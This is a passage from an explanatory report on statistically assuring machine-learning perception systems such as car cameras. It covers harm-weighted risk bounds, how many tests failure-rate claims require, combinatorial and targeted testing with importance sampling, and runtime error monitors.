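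The choice of Q determines how strict the bound is. If Q contains only one mix, results on the other classes can still hide failures on a rare one. If Q contains every possible mix, the worst mix consists entirely of the class with the largest h_g R_g, so the system must keep h_g R_g at or below τ in every class. When harms are equal across classes, this limits the error of the worst class, which worst-group training also tries to reduce.

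For the camera system from the first section, suppose an error in low sun is twice as harmful as one in ordinary daylight, and low sun makes up between 2% and 20% of use. The table gives the risk per 100 images, using the harm from one ordinary daylight error as the unit.

| | Low sun is 2% of use | Low sun is 20% of use |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 2.6 | 16.8 |
| New version | 2.9 | 24.4 |

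If the tolerable risk is 5, both versions are acceptable when low sun makes up 2% of use but not when it makes up 20%, so both fail. The developer could make the first version acceptable by reducing its low-sun error from 40% to 10.5%. It could instead restrict where and when customers use the system, so that low sun never exceeds about 5% of use.

Someone still has to choose the harm values, and the result can depend heavily on them. An encounter with a stopped school bus has a very small q_g, but an error there could kill a child, so a large h_g can make the class matter to the result. The bound also uses one error rate for each class. If the system does much worse in low sun on wet roads than in low sun generally, the developer will notice only by making low sun on wet roads a separate class.

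The National Academies warn that a single model designed to cope with every mix of conditions may be extremely conservative and perform poorly. A car could avoid many low-sun errors by braking whenever its detector's confidence was low, but it would also brake needlessly in ordinary daylight. The National Academies suggest combining robustness with adaptation, for instance by switching between models as conditions change. This requires a component that recognises the conditions, and that component will make errors too.

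### How many tests a claim needs

The bound requires the true error rates, but a developer only has test results. If a system's failure rate is R, the probability that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − R)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − R) ≈ 3/R

because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. This is the source of the 95% upper bound of 3/n used for school-bus encounters, known as the rule of three. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests.

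With 50 scenario classes and a separate claim for each, the total is 150,000. Even then, some of the claims could easily be wrong. If the true failure rate were 0.1% in every class, just too high to be acceptable, each class would have a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of the 50 would pass is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%.

To be 95% confident in all 50 claims together, the developer can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them, giving each claim a 0.1% chance of being wrongly accepted. Each class then needs about 6,900 tests.

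| Claim | Tests in each class | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 0.1% on average | No fixed number | 3,000 |
| Below 0.1% in each of 50 classes, with 95% confidence for each | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| Below 0.1% in all 50 classes, with 95% confidence for all together | 6,900 | 345,000 |

The pooled claim takes relatively few tests to support because it gives little information about any one class. If low sun makes up 2% of use, only about 60 of the 3,000 tests will be in low sun, and 60 tests without a failure leave an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate in those conditions.

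These totals assume that the system never fails a test, so it must be far better than the claim requires. A system with a true failure rate of 0.01%, ten times better than the limit, would have only a 50% chance of passing 6,900 tests without a failure, and practically no chance of doing so in all 50 classes. A developer can allow for some failures by running more tests. If one failure is allowed, a single claim of a rate below 0.1% takes about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000. The tests must also be independent, so 3,000 frames from a few drives would not be enough.

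### Combinations and classes that nobody lists

Fifty classes may be far too few. Paterson and colleagues use four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which gives 1,728 combinations. If all of them could occur, showing a failure rate below 0.1% in each one separately would take about 5 million tests, and showing it for all of them together with 95% confidence would take about 18 million. Paterson and colleagues ask for data on every viable combination but accept that complete coverage is probably impossible for most real systems.

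Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, point out that software testers use combinatorial testing to deal with this growth. A common version tests every pair of conditions at least once instead of every full combination. The stop-sign example has 183 pairs, such as heavy rain with a damaged sign, and fewer than 20 well-chosen combinations contain them all.

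Testing each pair of conditions once can reveal a gross fault, but it provides almost no information about failure rates. It can also miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together. Paterson and colleagues mention fog, an obscured sign and low light as one difficult combination. Ashmore and colleagues add that nobody had shown a practical benefit from reaching any particular level of coverage, so there was no sound basis for setting a threshold.

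A more basic objection is that the classes people define may not match what a neural network responds to. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference, Ryan and McDermid note that people describe driving conditions in terms of road layout, weather and other road users. A network receives only arrays of numbers, and may respond very differently to two scenes that look alike to a person. Ryan and McDermid argue that relying too much on human descriptions will lead to "false confidence".

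One of their examples is an object detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus. Another is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The car's software had repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian.

The street art is a good example, since few engineers would include murals in a catalogue of driving scenarios. The crash is a weaker one, because people pushing bicycles are an obvious class to test. Two examples also can't show how often failures fall outside the classes people would list. The chest X-ray study by Bissoto and colleagues is stronger evidence, because it found poorly classified groups that the recorded attributes had missed.

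Ryan and McDermid propose examining a trained network to find which inputs it handles reliably, then describing those inputs in terms safety engineers can use. They are unsure how feasible this is. Retraining could also change which inputs the network handles well, so developers might have to repeat the work after an update.

Their objection is a good reason not to rely on human-defined classes alone, but those classes are still useful. If a camera system fails on 40% of low-sun images, a test on low-sun images will reveal the problem regardless of how the network represents those images internally.

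### Reducing the number of tests

Developers can save many tests by setting stricter limits only where errors are more harmful. Suppose errors could be fatal in five of the 50 classes, which therefore need a failure rate below 0.1%, while 1% is tolerable in the other 45. Showing at 95% confidence that each class meets its limit then takes 5 × 3,000 + 45 × 300 = 28,500 tests, compared with 150,000 if all 50 had to meet the 0.1% limit.

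Merging the 45 less severe classes into one would reduce the total to 15,300, but it would bring back masking. If the 45 classes are equally common, a 1% limit on their average allows one class to fail 45% of the time, provided the others never fail. Merging is safer when developers have reason to expect similar failure rates as well as similar harm. Paterson and colleagues merged several rare wildlife warning signs into one class to balance their data, which seems reasonable if a car should respond to all of them the same way.

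A statistical model can instead keep the classes separate and share information between them. A simple version estimates a class's failure rate as

w × (rate observed in the class) + (1 − w) × (average rate over all classes)

where w is larger when the class has more tests or when failure rates vary more between classes. Suppose the average failure rate is 5%, true rates vary between classes with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and one class has 5 failures in 50 tests. Then w is about 0.3 and the estimate is 6.5%, instead of the 10% observed.

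This makes estimates for ordinary classes more reliable, but it can hide an exceptional one. If a class had 20 failures in 50 tests, the same formula would reduce the observed 40% to about 15%. A careful analyst would notice that 40% doesn't fit the assumed variation and would treat that class separately. With only two or three tests, though, the analyst might not be able to tell that the class is exceptional.

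Targeted search puts more of the tests where failures are likely. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method that first uses a statistical model to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. The tester then draws some tests from the suspected failure region and the rest from normal operation. Because this produces too many failures, the tester corrects the estimate by importance sampling:

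estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ F_i p(x_i) / m(x_i)

Here F_i is 1 if test i failed and 0 otherwise, p(x_i) is the probability (or density) of its conditions in normal operation, and m(x_i) is the corresponding value in the test plan.

Suppose a system fails only in a region that makes up 0.1% of normal operation, and fails half the time there. Its overall failure rate is 0.05%, so 3,000 ordinary tests would produce 1.5 failures on average, with a 22% chance of producing none. If half the tests are instead drawn from the failure region, about 750 will fail, and each failure is given a weight of about 0.002 to correct for the oversampling. The estimated failure rate is still 0.05% on average, but its standard error is about 26 times smaller.

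DNV, an assurance company, reports lower variance and tighter upper bounds than ordinary sampling in two case studies, on adaptive cruise control and a flying drone. The guarantee still depends on a realistic simulator or test setup and on the right distribution for normal operation. The search can also miss a failure region. In the example, a missed second region would receive only half as many tests as under ordinary sampling.

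Testers who use targeted search still need to consider different mixes of conditions, because the corrected failure rate is an average over one assumed mix. They can reweight the existing results for another mix without running new tests, but the estimate may be much less precise if that mix gives a lot of weight to conditions with few tests.

Developers can also add monitors that catch errors while the system is operating. Burton's examples include checking whether an object's apparent movement is plausible, comparing camera results with radar, and slowing the vehicle in certain weather. If a monitor catches a share d_g of the errors in class g and prevents their harm, the remaining error rate is

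R_g (1 − d_g)

A monitor that caught 90% of the camera system's low-sun errors would reduce the error rate in low sun from 40% to 4%. But the share of errors the monitor catches, d_g, can vary between classes as much as the error rate R_g does. A monitor that uses the same camera may catch most daylight errors but fail in low sun along with the detector, so developers need to test the monitor in each class too.

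Monitoring after release can also check the assumptions in the assurance case. The National Academies recommend that developers continually detect new conditions, collect data on them and retrain the system. Failures that the system doesn't detect are hard to count, but the mix of conditions is often easier to measure. A developer who assumed that low sun would never exceed 5% of use could check this using the time of day, the sun's position and local weather records. If the share rose to 8%, the first version's risk would be 7.3 daylight errors per 100 images, above the limit of 5, even if its error rate in each class stayed the same.
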